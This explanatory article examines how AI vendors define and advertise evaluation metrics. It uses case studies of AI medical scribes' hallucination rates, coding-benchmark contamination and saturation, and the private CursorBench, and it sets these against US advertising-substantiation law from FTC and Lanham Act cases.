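# Vendor-defined evaluation metrics in AI product claims and how to scrutinize them

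## What a vendor-defined metric is and why such metrics are hard to compare

A vendor-defined metric is a measure of a product's quality for which the seller chose the definition, test material and scoring. AI vendors publish many such metrics, such as accuracy percentages, error rates, and scores for safety or trustworthiness. Hospitals, employers and government offices read these figures when deciding what to buy. Most kinds of AI software have no agreed method of measurement, so two companies that both advertise "accuracy" may have measured different things.

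Even when a company calculates a vendor-defined metric honestly and carefully, a buyer may be unable to interpret it, because the figure depends on a series of choices that the buyer cannot infer from the result alone.

### The choices behind a number

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, take the testing of AI systems apart into its components. Among these are the criterion (the aspect of an output that makes it good), the metric (a mathematical function that puts a number on the criterion), the test data, the evaluator and the baseline. For an advertised number, seven choices matter most:

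- The construct is the quality the company wants to capture, such as accuracy or safety, as distinct from the number that stands in for it.
- The unit of count is what the company counts errors per: a sentence, a claim, a document or a user.
- The test sample is the set of cases on which the company ran its product. When the items and the scoring rule stay fixed so that people can compare systems, the set is a benchmark.
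- The grader is the person, program or AI model that decides whether an output counts as an error.
- The severity threshold is how bad an error must be before it enters the figure.
- The comparison point is the rival product, older version or human worker beside which the company sets its result.
- The date determines which version of the product, and of its rivals, the figure describes.

Carro and colleagues warn against confusing the criterion with the metric, because anyone who treats them as one thing can no longer ask whether the metric suits its purpose. That question is about validity, the degree to which a metric measures the quality it is named after. Precision is a different property: how narrowly a measurement pins down its own result, and how closely repeated measurements agree. Suppose a company checked the spelling of ten million sentences, found 99.98% of them free of mistakes,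 and called the result "clinical accuracy". The figure would be very precise, and a second count would reproduce it. As a measure of clinical accuracy it would have almost no validity, since a correctly spelled sentence can name the wrong drug. More test cases would sharpen the figure without making it any more valid. (Machine-learning papers also use "precision" for the share of a detector's alarms that turn out to be right, which is a separate idea.)

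### TORTUS: one set of errors, several rates

AI scribes are a useful example because some of their makers have published detailed error figures. A scribe records a conversation between clinician and patient, and a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) drafts the clinical note from the transcript. The clinician then checks the draft and signs it. The draft can contain hallucinations and omissions. A hallucination is an AI output that is false or unsupported by its source, which here means a statement in the note that nothing in the conversation supports. An omission is something clinically relevant that the patient or clinician said but that is missing from the note.

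*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 experiments in which the scribe company TORTUS tested the drafting step. The researchers, all TORTUS employees when they wrote the paper, changed the instructions or the workflow from one experiment to the next and collected 25 notes each time, nearly all from mock primary-care consultations. The resulting 450 notes contained 12,999 sentences. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript and marked 191 sentences that lacked evidence there. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

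Dividing the 191 hallucinations by the number of sentences gives 1.47%, the rate in the paper's abstract. Dividing them by the number of notes gives 0.42 hallucinations per note. The two rates describe the same errors and differ only because the average note had about 29 sentences. The reviewers graded 84 of the errors "major", meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management if nobody corrected it. That is about 19 major errors per 100 notes. If the product and the patients resembled those in the test, the drafts for a doctor who signs 30 notes a day would contain five or six major errors daily.

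The 1.47% figure is precise by ordinary standards, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 1.7% if the sentences are treated as independent. The other choices make it harder to establish that the figure is valid as "the hallucination rate" of a scribe.

The sample is one of them. The 18 experiments include set-ups that no customer would receive. In one, which TORTUS rejected, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript and wrote the note from that list. That experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Another used notes that clinicians had written by hand. In one of the two best set-ups, the doctors found 3 hallucinations in 25 notes, or 0.12 per note, though 25 notes are too few to show much about a product in daily use. The pooled rate may well overstate what the company's customers saw, and it doesn't describe any single version of the tool.

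The choice of unit also affects how omissions compare with hallucinations. TORTUS counted omissions per transcript sentence and found 1,712 missing sentences out of 49,590, or 3.45%. Compared with the 1.47% hallucination rate, this makes omissions look a little more than twice as common. Per note, however, there were 3.8 omissions and 0.42 hallucinations, a ratio of nine to one. Reviewers graded a higher share of hallucinations as major (44%, against 17% of omissions), but the 286 major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

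The choice of baseline also matters. Asgari and colleagues describe the rates in their best results as lower than those for human-written notes, which an earlier study put at 1 error and 4 omissions per note. But they count only major errors in their own results, while the human rate covers errors of every grade. Their claim still holds when all omissions are counted, at 3.4 and 2.2 per note in their two best set-ups, but different graders produced the human figure. In the company's own experiment with hand-written notes, the clinicians hallucinated slightly more than the model and omitted less.

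The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4. TORTUS's summary of the work, *CREOLA*, describes the model as the early 2024 version and adds that newer models probably make fewer errors. That is likely, but nobody can calculate the size of the improvement from the old figure.

### Abridge: a rate of errors caught

Abridge, an American scribe company, measured something different. Its August 2025 white paper, *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, describes a program that checks the first draft of a note for claims the conversation does not support and passes them to a second program for correction. Abridge tested the checker on an internal benchmark of more than 10,000 realistic clinical encounters containing claims the company had deliberately altered. The checker caught 97% of the unsupported claims, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model released in 2024, caught 82%.

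Abridge adds that the general model misses six times as many errors. The general model misses 18% and Abridge's checker misses 3%, so the ratio is 18 ÷ 3 = 6. Abridge's checker also catches 1.18 times as many errors (97 ÷ 82). Both ratios are correct, but the ratio of misses is much more sensitive to rounding because the miss rates are small. If the true detection rates were anywhere from 96.5% to 97.5% and from 81.5% to 82.5%, the ratio of misses could be as low as 5 or as high as 7.4. Elsewhere Abridge advertises its technology as "6x more likely to find and fix hallucinations", which does not follow from the published rates, because a system that finds 97 of 100 errors is only 1.18 times as likely to find one as a system that finds 82.

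Hospitals would want to know how many errors remain in the note when the doctor opens it. To calculate that from the catch rate, they need the average number of unsupported claims in the first draft. If a draft held two on average, a checker that missed 3% would leave 6 per 100 notes; if it held 0.2, the checker would leave 0.6 per 100. Abridge does not publish this average. TORTUS's figure of 0.42 per note is not a valid substitute, because a different model wrote those drafts and the doctors counted sentences instead of claims. Errors that a company plants in a benchmark may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones its product makes on its own.

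The white paper also gives no rate of false alarms, meaning correct claims that the checker flags as unsupported. A checker that flagged every claim would catch 100% of the errors and be useless. How much false alarms matter depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing being detected is among the cases tested. In a hypothetical note with 50 claims, one of them unsupported, a checker that wrongly flagged 2% of the correct claims would raise about one false alarm for each real error. If it wrongly flagged 10%, it would raise about five, and its catch rate could still be 97%. Abridge's correction program can rewrite a flagged claim, delete it, or dismiss the flag as mistaken, so a false alarm that the program fails to dismiss can remove a true statement and create an omission. A real error stays in the note if the checker catches it but the program dismisses the flag.

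### Severity and the boundary of an error

Both companies sort their errors, but differently. TORTUS divides errors into major and minor, then rates the risk of each major error by combining five levels of likelihood with five levels of harm: minor, significant, considerable, major and catastrophic. "Major" therefore has two meanings in the same paper. On the harm scale, it covers outcomes such as the death of one patient.

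Abridge grades each claim as directly supported, reasonable inference, questionable inference, unmentioned, or contradiction. It also grades the severity of claims without direct support. An error is major if most clinicians would expect it to affect care badly or to carry a real chance of substantial harm, moderate if it could plausibly affect care but is unlikely to cause substantial harm, and minimal if it has little or no effect. Suppose a note wrongly records that the doctor ordered a routine blood test. The error is probably major under TORTUS's rule, since it changes the patient's management, but probably moderate under Abridge's.

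The line between an inference and a hallucination can also be drawn in different places. Abridge gives the example of a note that mentions diabetes after a conversation about a patient's metformin dose and blood-sugar monitoring, although nobody said the word. Abridge counts this as a reasonable inference, but a reviewer who requires explicit evidence for each statement would mark it as an error.

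In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues at the scribe company Augnito tested how much the definition of a hallucination can affect the measured rate. They had an AI grader check notes from 100 consultations, first flagging any claim that nobody had explicitly stated, then accepting inferences a trained clinician would draw. The average hallucination rate fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. Human annotators arrived at 10.4%, which favours the more generous definition. However, the second grader could also consult medical reference material and look for evidence in every section of the note, so the new definition may not explain the whole drop. Augnito also has an interest in the definition that gives products like its own better scores.

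The table sets out the seven choices for the two companies' headline figures.

| Choice | TORTUS: 1.47% hallucination rate | Abridge: 97% caught |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | How often a drafted note contains unsupported text | How well a checker finds unsupported claims |
| Unit of count | Sentence in the note | Unsupported claim |
| Test sample | 450 notes from 18 set-ups | Internal benchmark of over 10,000 encounters with altered claims |
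| Grader | Two doctors per note, then a senior clinician | Abridge's own labels, with physician annotation and validation |
| Severity threshold | None for the headline; 84 of 191 errors major | None for the headline; no breakdown by severity |
| Comparison point | Earlier error rates for human-written notes | GPT-4o |
| Date | GPT-4 of early 2024 | White paper of August 2025 |

### Why no one can convert one figure into another

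Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that a third company, Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. TORTUS's rate of major hallucinations is about 650 per 100,000 sentences, or about 18,700 per 100,000 notes. To conclude that Pieces was hundreds or many thousands of times safer, a buyer would have to assume that "severe" at Pieces means what "major" means at TORTUS, and guess which unit Pieces used. If Pieces counted per sentence and its summaries were as long as TORTUS's notes, its rate would allow one severe error in about 3,500 summaries, compared with one in 100,000 if it counted per summary.

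To put the three companies on one scale, a buyer would need at least the following:

- the unit behind "1 per 100,000", and the number of outputs Pieces examined to arrive at it
- the average number of sentences and of factual claims in each company's notes
- the number of unsupported claims in Abridge's drafts before and after correction, and the checker's false-alarm rate
- the point on Abridge's five-level scale at which a claim starts to count as unsupported, and the equivalent rule at the other two companies
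- each company's definition of its gravest category, with examples
- the identity of the graders, and how often two of them agreed on the same note
- the version of the product behind each figure.

Even this would give only an approximate conversion, because written definitions leave room for judgement. Having one group of graders mark a sample of notes from all three companies would be more reliable. Newer figures are also hard to compare. In 2026 Abridge reported a "25% relative increase" on its own quality rubric with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which could mean a rise from 20 to 25 or from 72 to 90.

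### Studies that measured several scribes in one way

Researchers have begun to grade competing products on a common test. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, played eight recorded consultations, performed by actors, to seven commercial scribes between August 2024 and January 2025. They counted the errors per consultation, and four doctors rated the severity of each error from 1 to 5. Every scribe made errors. The median number of omissions per consultation ranged from 1 to 6 across products, and the median number of hallucinations from 0 to 1. Because the recordings, the unit and the graders were the same for all seven, a buyer can fairly say that one product omitted several times as much as another.

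A study by the US Veterans Health Administration added human clinicians to the comparison. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same five recorded visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher for all five visits. The Hospitalist reports that the widest gap was for a visit about back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. According to NEJM Clinician, the researchers did not name the vendors, so a hospital cannot look up how the product it is considering scored.

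The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed the procurement test that the Canadian province used to approve 20 AI scribes, which was based on notes from two simulated recordings. Nine of the 20 fabricated information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording. These figures count the vendors whose scribes made each error, so they don't measure how often the errors would occur in a clinic. The vendors generated the notes offline and submitted them with a signed statement that they had not edited them, and accuracy counted for only 20 of the evaluation's 530 points. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports consultant Will Falk's objection that newer and better systems have appeared since the test.

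Even when products take the same test, the results depend on the tester's choices. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how much those choices matter in *One note in three*. They ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and obtained 565 notes. AI models proposed thousands of possible errors. Two other AI graders were told to reject every one they defensibly could, with a third model breaking ties, and 618 errors remained. By this count, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. The share was 43.4% for the mock consultations from which TORTUS had also drawn its transcripts. That is about thirty times TORTUS's 1.47%, but the two figures don't contradict each other, because Fox and colleagues counted notes with any verified error, including omissions, while TORTUS's figure is for hallucinated sentences.

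Fox and colleagues then regraded a fifth of the notes, changing only the grader's instructions. The same model reviewed the same 1,295 candidate errors, but was told to uphold any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. The share it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Using a different developer's model with the original, stricter instructions roughly doubled the share of notes with errors, to 54.8%. The lenient instructions also narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the three scribes from 4.5-fold to 1.2-fold, and two of them swapped ranks.

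Clinicians who checked samples without knowing the panel's verdicts confirmed nearly all of the errors it had kept. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be real errors, which suggests that the strict count is too low. Fox and colleagues treat neither count as the true rate. Their result means that scores from the same test can be compared with each other, but a buyer should still ask whether a different grader would produce the same ranking.

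### Who should choose and check these numbers

Any advertised figure for an AI product depends on choices about what to measure and how, and there are five main views on who should make those choices and verify the result. Some people would leave the matter to companies, which know their products best and lose customers if their figures prove misleading. Others would let companies choose their own methods but require them to have proof of a figure before advertising it. A third group wants companies to publish the definitions, samples and grading rules behind their figures so that buyers can judge for themselves. A fourth wants standards bodies to set one method for each kind of product so that companies' figures are comparable. A fifth would have independent evaluators do the measuring, since they neither make the product nor depend on its maker for the result.

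## The case for letting companies define their own metrics

Companies often release a new kind of AI product before anyone has agreed how to test it. Supporters of letting companies choose their own metrics argue that waiting for an agreed measure would leave a company with nothing to test with, and that borrowing an older one could mean testing the wrong thing.

Some companies that build AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, have written their own tests because they found existing ones inadequate. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, created *τ-bench* because existing benchmarks did not test how agents dealt with human users or followed a particular business's rules. Customer-service agents have to do both. Cognition, a coding company, gives a similar reason for its in-house test in *Introducing FrontierCode*, saying that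 developers designed the older tests for less capable models. Pieces Technologies defended its hallucination rate by arguing that the industry had no agreed classification of such errors.

Cursor, whose software lets programmers hand work to AI agents, has made the fullest case for a private test. Jain argues in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that public programming benchmarks concentrate on bug fixes and puzzles, describe each task in unrealistic detail, and often reject correct solutions that their designers did not foresee. The company's test, CursorBench, uses requests that Cursor's engineers typed while working. A tool traces finished code back to the request that produced it, so each task pairs a real request with a solution that someone accepted. AI graders score the agent's attempt.

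Jain also argues that "static or misaligned benchmarks" end up testing the wrong things as developers' habits change. Cursor therefore replaces or adds tasks every few months, and the typical task roughly doubled in size between the benchmark's first and third versions. A standard that took years to agree on could not be updated that quickly.

Jain's most important claim is that CursorBench's rankings match developers' experience of the models better than those of public benchmarks do. If so, CursorBench is the more valid test. The evidence is a chart comparing the rankings with Cursor's measurements of live use, but Cursor chose those measurements too, and Jain describes them only as proxies for the quality of the agent's work. The tasks come from Cursor's own engineering team, so they probably represent programming at Cursor well, but a bank with decades-old software has less reason to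 trust the ranking.

### Contamination and saturation

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or their answers, so the model can score well by recalling them. This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI selected from an older benchmark in 2024. For each problem, the model receives a bug report from an open-source project and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see.

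OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Google's model did so when given only a task's identification number.

Recall from training was especially useful because many of the tests were unfair. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most of the faulty tests required details or functions that the problem never mentioned. One required a parameter named exactly "edit_only". GPT-5.2's written reasoning on that task mentions the parameter and the software version that introduced it, which suggests it learned about them in training.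 The faulty problems make up about 82 of the 500, so a model that had never seen the answers would have struggled to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its practical maximum that it no longer separates them. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but the best pass rate on its 731 public problems also rose quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI then audited the problems, estimated that about 30% were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, sound problems could account for at most about 70 points of the top score, so at least 10 points came from broken ones. Some of the broken problems had tests so lax that incomplete fixes passed.

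Saturated benchmarks can mislead buyers as well as researchers. Jain reports that small models such as Anthropic's Haiku can match or beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on some public benchmarks, although developers find them very different from GPT-5 to work with.

These failures support the case for private tests. OpenAI drew the same conclusion and now wants more benchmarks whose tasks experts write privately. But OpenAI could demonstrate the faults only because both sets of problems were open to inspection.

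### Company tests that others adopted

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified. It had three experts review each of 1,699 existing problems and published the 500 that passed, and other developers soon routinely reported scores on them. This turned the test into a shared standard, but models could also easily learn the published answers during training.

Sierra's τ-bench has lasted better. In each task, one AI model plays a customer, and the agent being tested has a written policy and tools for changing a database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state. Anyone who has the tasks and the code can repeat the scoring without relying on Sierra's judgement.

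The test also introduced a metric called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task on all *k* attempts, averaged over tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of single attempts. One always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, so its pass^8 is 60%. The other has an independent 60% chance on every attempt at every task, so its pass^8 is 0.6^8, or about 1.7%. Yao and colleagues found that even the best agents of 2024 succeeded on fewer than half the tasks, and their pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

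Sierra had a commercial interest in tests of customer-service agents, yet competitors and academics adopted τ-bench. Sierra reports that Anthropic used it to advertise successive Claude models and discussed pass^k in its model cards, where developers report test results. MedAgentBench applied the approach to hospital records, reporting that no standard test existed there either. Others criticised τ-bench for covering only retail and airlines, and built broader tests. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), one of the latest, covers ten domains and adds customers' emotions.

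Publication also let outsiders correct the test. Sierra's *τ-Bench* lists more than 75 task repairs for its 2026 version, based on an analysis by Cuadron and colleagues. The repairs removed wrong expected actions, impossible constraints and other faults. In *TAU-bench Airline*, Princeton researchers who rerun agents on the benchmark explain that they withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because its demonstration file contained examples from the test.

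Company-made tests do not always favour their makers. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 62.1% on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of clinical reasoning, compared with 60.5% for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol and 56.7% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7.

### Cursor's private benchmark

In October 2025, Cursor advertised its coding model, Composer, with results on an early version of CursorBench, but released neither the tasks nor the grading code. In *Composer*, Cursor claimed "frontier coding results" at four times the speed of similar models. The chart sorted rivals into four classes and gave only the best result in each, so readers could not look up a particular competitor's score. In a footnote, Cursor acknowledged that GPT-5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, both in its "Best Frontier" class, outperformed Composer.

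According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), users of the forum Hacker News asked where to find out exactly what CursorBench measures, and the news site WinBuzzer complained that the grouped scores hid individual models' results. The programmer Willison (2025) found no way to use Composer except through Cursor's own software, which made it harder for outsiders to run their own tests.

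Cursor has since become much more open about results. As of December 2026, its leaderboard for CursorBench 4.1 has 53 entries, each with the model's name, effort setting (how much reasoning it does), score and cost per task. Cursor also describes what each version added in a changelog, and cautions in a note that small differences may not be statistically meaningful. The leaderboard still doesn't show the tasks or how many there are.

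The results also reflect poorly on SpaceX, which now owns the test. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, tbreak reported, and *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes the later change of name. SpaceX's own Grok 4.7 ranks 22nd on the leaderboard, scoring 48.6% at $10.19 per task, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at its high setting scores 54.5% at $3.87. It is harder to suspect Cursor of simply rigging the test when it publishes results like these.

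However, keeping the tasks private did not keep the code behind them out of training. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that SpaceXAI was launching Grok 4.5 for coding and office work. Cursor, which helped train the model, discloses in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an earlier copy of its codebase, the source of many CursorBench tasks, accidentally entered the training data. Cursor said this gave the model an advantage of unclear size, left its CursorBench score out of the launch chart, and removed the data for future models. Cursor's leaderboard for version 3.2 listed the model at 66.7% with a warning.

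The disclosure was honest, but outsiders could not have discovered the problem themselves. A private test protects against contamination only if the company that owns it keeps it away from the models it trains, and Cursor both owns CursorBench and trains models that are tested on it. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 technical report*, the company uses CursorBench throughout training and evaluation. Even if no task enters the training data, a company that repeatedly keeps the best-scoring version of a model will gradually fit the model to the test.

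Six weeks after the Grok 4.5 launch, Musk announced that Grok 4.6 had taken first place on CursorBench. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) reports scores of 70.8% for Grok and 70.5% for Anthropic's Fable 5. That gap is too small to support a ranking. If each task were an independent pass or fail, even 10,000 tasks would leave a standard error of about half a point on a score of 70%. The claim that Grok was much cheaper had stronger support, at $2.81 per task against $17.32.

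By December, Grok 4.6 had dropped to 29th, with 44.3%, on a harder set of tasks and against newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.2% on version 3.2 and 40.9% on version 4.1, so a buyer can't compare scores across versions. Smaller revisions can matter too. Between versions 4.0 and 4.1, Cursor modified some problems and gave agents more time. Grok 4.6 at its high setting rose from 40.4% to 41.3%, passing GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, which fell from 41.7% to 40.9%. This may be chance, or the new version may be fairer, but nobody outside Cursor can examine the altered problems to find out.

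Other publications repeat the figures without solving this problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes CursorBench in its data but takes the results from Cursor's leaderboard, so a buyer who sees the same score in both places still has only one measurement.

### What secrecy protects

Advocates are right that a fully published test does not stay useful for long when every developer trains on public code. Published tests can also contain many errors, even when they are built with care. Three experts checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified, yet later reviewers found dozens of faulty ones. CursorBench may well contain similar faults, but outsiders cannot find them because its tasks are private. AI laboratories' safety scores have the same problem when they come from private tests.

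Private tests can also disagree. In July 2026 the pseudonymous commentator Tenobrus (2026) noted that Cursor's Composer 2.5 looked very good on Cursor's benchmark and very poor on Cognition's. A new Cognition model did well on Cognition's benchmark. Each company may have measured the work its own customers do, or each may have tuned its model to its own test. A buyer would need to see the tasks to tell which.

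OpenAI's recommendations indicate which safeguards advocates of private testing would accept. They include having experts write original tasks, checking models for signs that they have seen those tasks, and protecting datasets with passwords. Cursor now also names rivals, logs changes, and promptly discloses when test material reaches a model in training. None of these safeguards requires a company to reveal a test it is still using.

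An advocate could also propose that companies publish each set of tasks and its grading code once they stop using it. Outsiders could then check old scores, with little downside because no one would still have a reason to game the test. If the tasks came from confidential code, an outside reviewer could, for example, inspect them under a duty of secrecy. SWE-Bench Pro takes a third approach and draws on both public and private code. Outsiders can audit the public part, and a model that does much better there than on comparable private problems has probably seen some of the answers.

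## The view that an advertised number needs proof before it is published

A regulator can let a company keep its test private and still require it to hold evidence for what it advertises. People who favour this approach ask only that a company have good grounds, which lawyers call substantiation, for believing a number before publishing it. US law has required substantiation for all advertising since the early 1970s, so supporters can draw on decades of decisions about sunburn remedies, painkillers and motor oil.

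### What makes an advertisement deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. In a policy statement to Congress, the FTC (1983) set out three conditions for calling a practice deceptive:

- The company says something, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
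- The practice would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. When a company addresses a particular group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group, so it judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

The agency does not have to find a buyer whom the company actually fooled. It also presumes that explicit claims are material, because a company is unlikely to advertise something buyers do not care about. An advertised accuracy rate therefore meets the third condition, materiality, almost automatically.

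A company that measures 80% and advertises 99% plainly breaks this rule. An unchecked number is a harder case, because it may turn out to be true. The FTC (1984) addressed such claims in a second policy statement. Buyers assume that a company has some basis for its factual claims about a product. If it has none, they are acting on a false impression, even if the product later proves to be as good as advertised. The company must therefore have a "reasonable basis" for the claim before the advertisement appears.

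The FTC may consider evidence gathered after a claim is published when deciding whether to bring a case, how good the earlier evidence was, or how broad an order to impose, but that evidence cannot make up for having had no basis for the claim at the start. This matters for software that changes every few months. A company that advertises 99% for a new version after testing only the old one needs a reason, when it publishes the number, to think the result carries over.

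### How much proof is enough

The requirement comes from a 1972 case about Un-Burn, a sunburn product that Pfizer claimed in its advertising "anesthetizes nerves". *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 article in the Duke Law Journal, recounts that Pfizer had tested the product's safety but not whether it worked on people. The company had injected the active ingredient into guinea pigs, which is weak evidence about a product people spread on their skin.

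According to *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (Armstrong, 2021), the FTC reasoned that a manufacturer can check its own claims at much less cost to society than consumers can, and that a buyer "should not be compelled to enter into an economic gamble" on whether a product works. Hobbs, who helped draft the opinion, recalls that it shifted the burden of proof in false-advertising cases. The FTC could now ask for a company's evidence and act if it was inadequate, without having to prove the claim false.

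This reasoning partly rebuts the argument that customers will punish companies for misleading metrics. The FTC accepts that argument for cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, and it looks closely before bringing a deception case over such a product. Those conditions don't hold for an AI system that a hospital buys once, at great expense, and cannot easily evaluate.

Six considerations, known as the Pfizer factors, determine how much evidence a company needs. Suppose a company advertises software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays as "99% accurate". The factors would apply roughly as follows:

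- The type of claim: an exact percentage is a factual statement that someone can check, and this one concerns health, where the FTC expects more care.
- The product: the software is a medical tool, and the hospital may not notice its mistakes.
- The consequences of a false claim: a patient whose collapsed lung goes unnoticed may die.
- The benefits of a truthful claim: good software could speed up treatment, so the FTC should not demand so much proof that no company could afford to advertise it.
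- The cost of developing the evidence: hospitals already hold many X-rays that radiologists have read, so a large test would cost far less than a clinical trial.
- The amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable: radiologists would probably expect images from several hospitals, none of them used to train the software, with specialists' readings for comparison.

Most of these factors call for a large, careful test. If the software judged 99 of 100 X-rays correctly, its true rate could plausibly be as low as about 95%. With 9,900 correct out of 10,000, the plausible range is 98.8% to 99.2%. The same claim for an app that sorts holiday photographs would need much less support, and a competent in-house check might be enough.

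The Duke article criticised the factors because nobody had assigned them weights, so an advertiser could apply them conscientiously and the FTC could then apply them and reach the opposite result. The article also argued that Congress had expected the law to depend on whether a claim was true. Senator Wheeler, an author of the 1938 amendment that extended Section 5 to consumers, had said that the FTC could ordinarily do nothing about a manufacturer who honestly believed his rayon was the best in the world.

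The uncertainty is worse for new kinds of AI product, because experts may not yet agree on what counts as adequate testing. Pieces Technologies argued in its defence that its industry had no agreed classification of errors, but that argument in effect concerns only the sixth factor, and the other five still apply. A company can still be expected to have run a sensible test even where experts disagree about the right one.

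### Claims that tests prove something

A company that advertises "tests prove our product is better" makes a claim about both its product and its evidence. Lawyers call this an establishment claim, and the FTC expects the company to have at least the evidence it advertises. The FTC's *In the Matter of Sterling Drug, Inc* (1983), a decision about Bayer aspirin and other painkillers, required the manufacturer to have two well-controlled clinical tests before advertising a painkiller as proven superior, but only a reasonable basis for other superiority claims. According to Pink Sheet's *Sterling Will Pay FTC $375,000 to Settle Midol Complaint*, the FTC had earlier demanded two trials for any claim that a painkiller was superior to a rival's.

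A company can make an establishment claim without using the word "proven". In a case about Anacin, the FTC found that advertisements conveyed proof of superiority even though they generally did not use the word "established". A figure such as 99% probably also suggests proof, since most readers would assume that somebody ran a test to get it.

Competitors can challenge these claims under the Lanham Act, the federal statute on trademarks and false advertising, which lets a company sue over a rival's false claims that are likely to damage it. Beebe (2014), in *Trademark Law*, divides unlawful claims into those that are literally false, false by necessary implication, or merely misleading. The company that sues must prove its case, but how much it must prove depends on the advertisement's wording. If the rival says only that its product is better, the company must prove that it is not, whereas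 if the rival says that tests prove its product is better, the company can win by showing that the tests do not prove this.

In *Castrol, Inc. v. Quaker State Corporation* (1992), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this distinction to a television commercial for motor oil. Quaker State told viewers that up to half of all engine wear can happen when a car starts, and that "tests prove" its oil protected better at that moment than any other leading oil of the same grade. The narrator said the oil "protected faster, so it protected better". The tests had mostly timed how long oil took to reach distant parts of the engine. In one, at minus 20 degrees Fahrenheit, Quaker State's oil took 345 seconds, while four competitors' oils took between 430 and 510.

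Castrol disputed that getting oil to the engine parts faster protected them better. Its experts testified that oil left in the engine from the last drive lubricates the parts until fresh oil arrives, so a shorter wait makes no difference. Rohm and Haas, the company that made Quaker State's additive and ran the tests, had looked for a difference in 1987 by measuring metal debris in the oil. It found no significant difference after 64 starts. It then ran the engines warm between starts to burn off the leftover oil, and still found no significant difference.

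The court upheld a preliminary ban on the commercial. It explained that a challenger can succeed by showing either that the tests were too unreliable to support the claim or that even reliable tests would not establish it. Castrol succeeded in the second way, because Quaker State's tests measured how fast the oil flowed and its commercial made a claim about something else. The court therefore did not need to consider whether the tests were reliable.

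Castrol also won a ban on claims of better protection that did not mention tests. This required positive evidence that the oil was no better, which the 1987 results provided.

Advertisers can also misdescribe a test. In *Vidal Sassoon, Inc. v. Bristol-Myers Company* (1981), the Second Circuit applied the Lanham Act to a shampoo commercial in which a model said that more than 900 women like her had taken part in tests, and that Body on Tap got higher ratings than named competitors. In fact, about 200 women had tried each shampoo, and about a third of the "women" were aged 13 to 18. For one quality, Body on Tap led Sassoon by 12 percentage points when Bristol-Myers counted only "outstanding" and "excellent" ratings. Adding "very good" and "good" cut the lead to one point. An AI company makes the same kind of choice when it decides how serious an error must be to be counted.

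### Ambiguous claims and puffery

If reasonable buyers could take an advertisement in more than one way and one of those meanings is false, the FTC holds the seller liable for the false one, even if it misleads only a significant minority of those buyers.

"Accuracy" is especially open to different readings. Mondaq's *NAD Continues to Scrutinize AI Claims* quotes a Kami Vision advertisement promising that its AI fall detector had "99% accuracy, meaning no more false alerts". But a detector that made one judgement a minute and got 99% of them right would still make about 14 mistakes a day, and all of them could be false alerts.

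A footnote may not protect the seller, because many people read only the headline. Litton Industries advertised a survey of service technicians and disclosed in fine print that it covered only agencies authorised by Litton. The FTC ruled that the fine print did not correct the impression the headline gave. An AI company that tests its product only on favourable cases faces the same risk if it discloses this only in a note under a large percentage.

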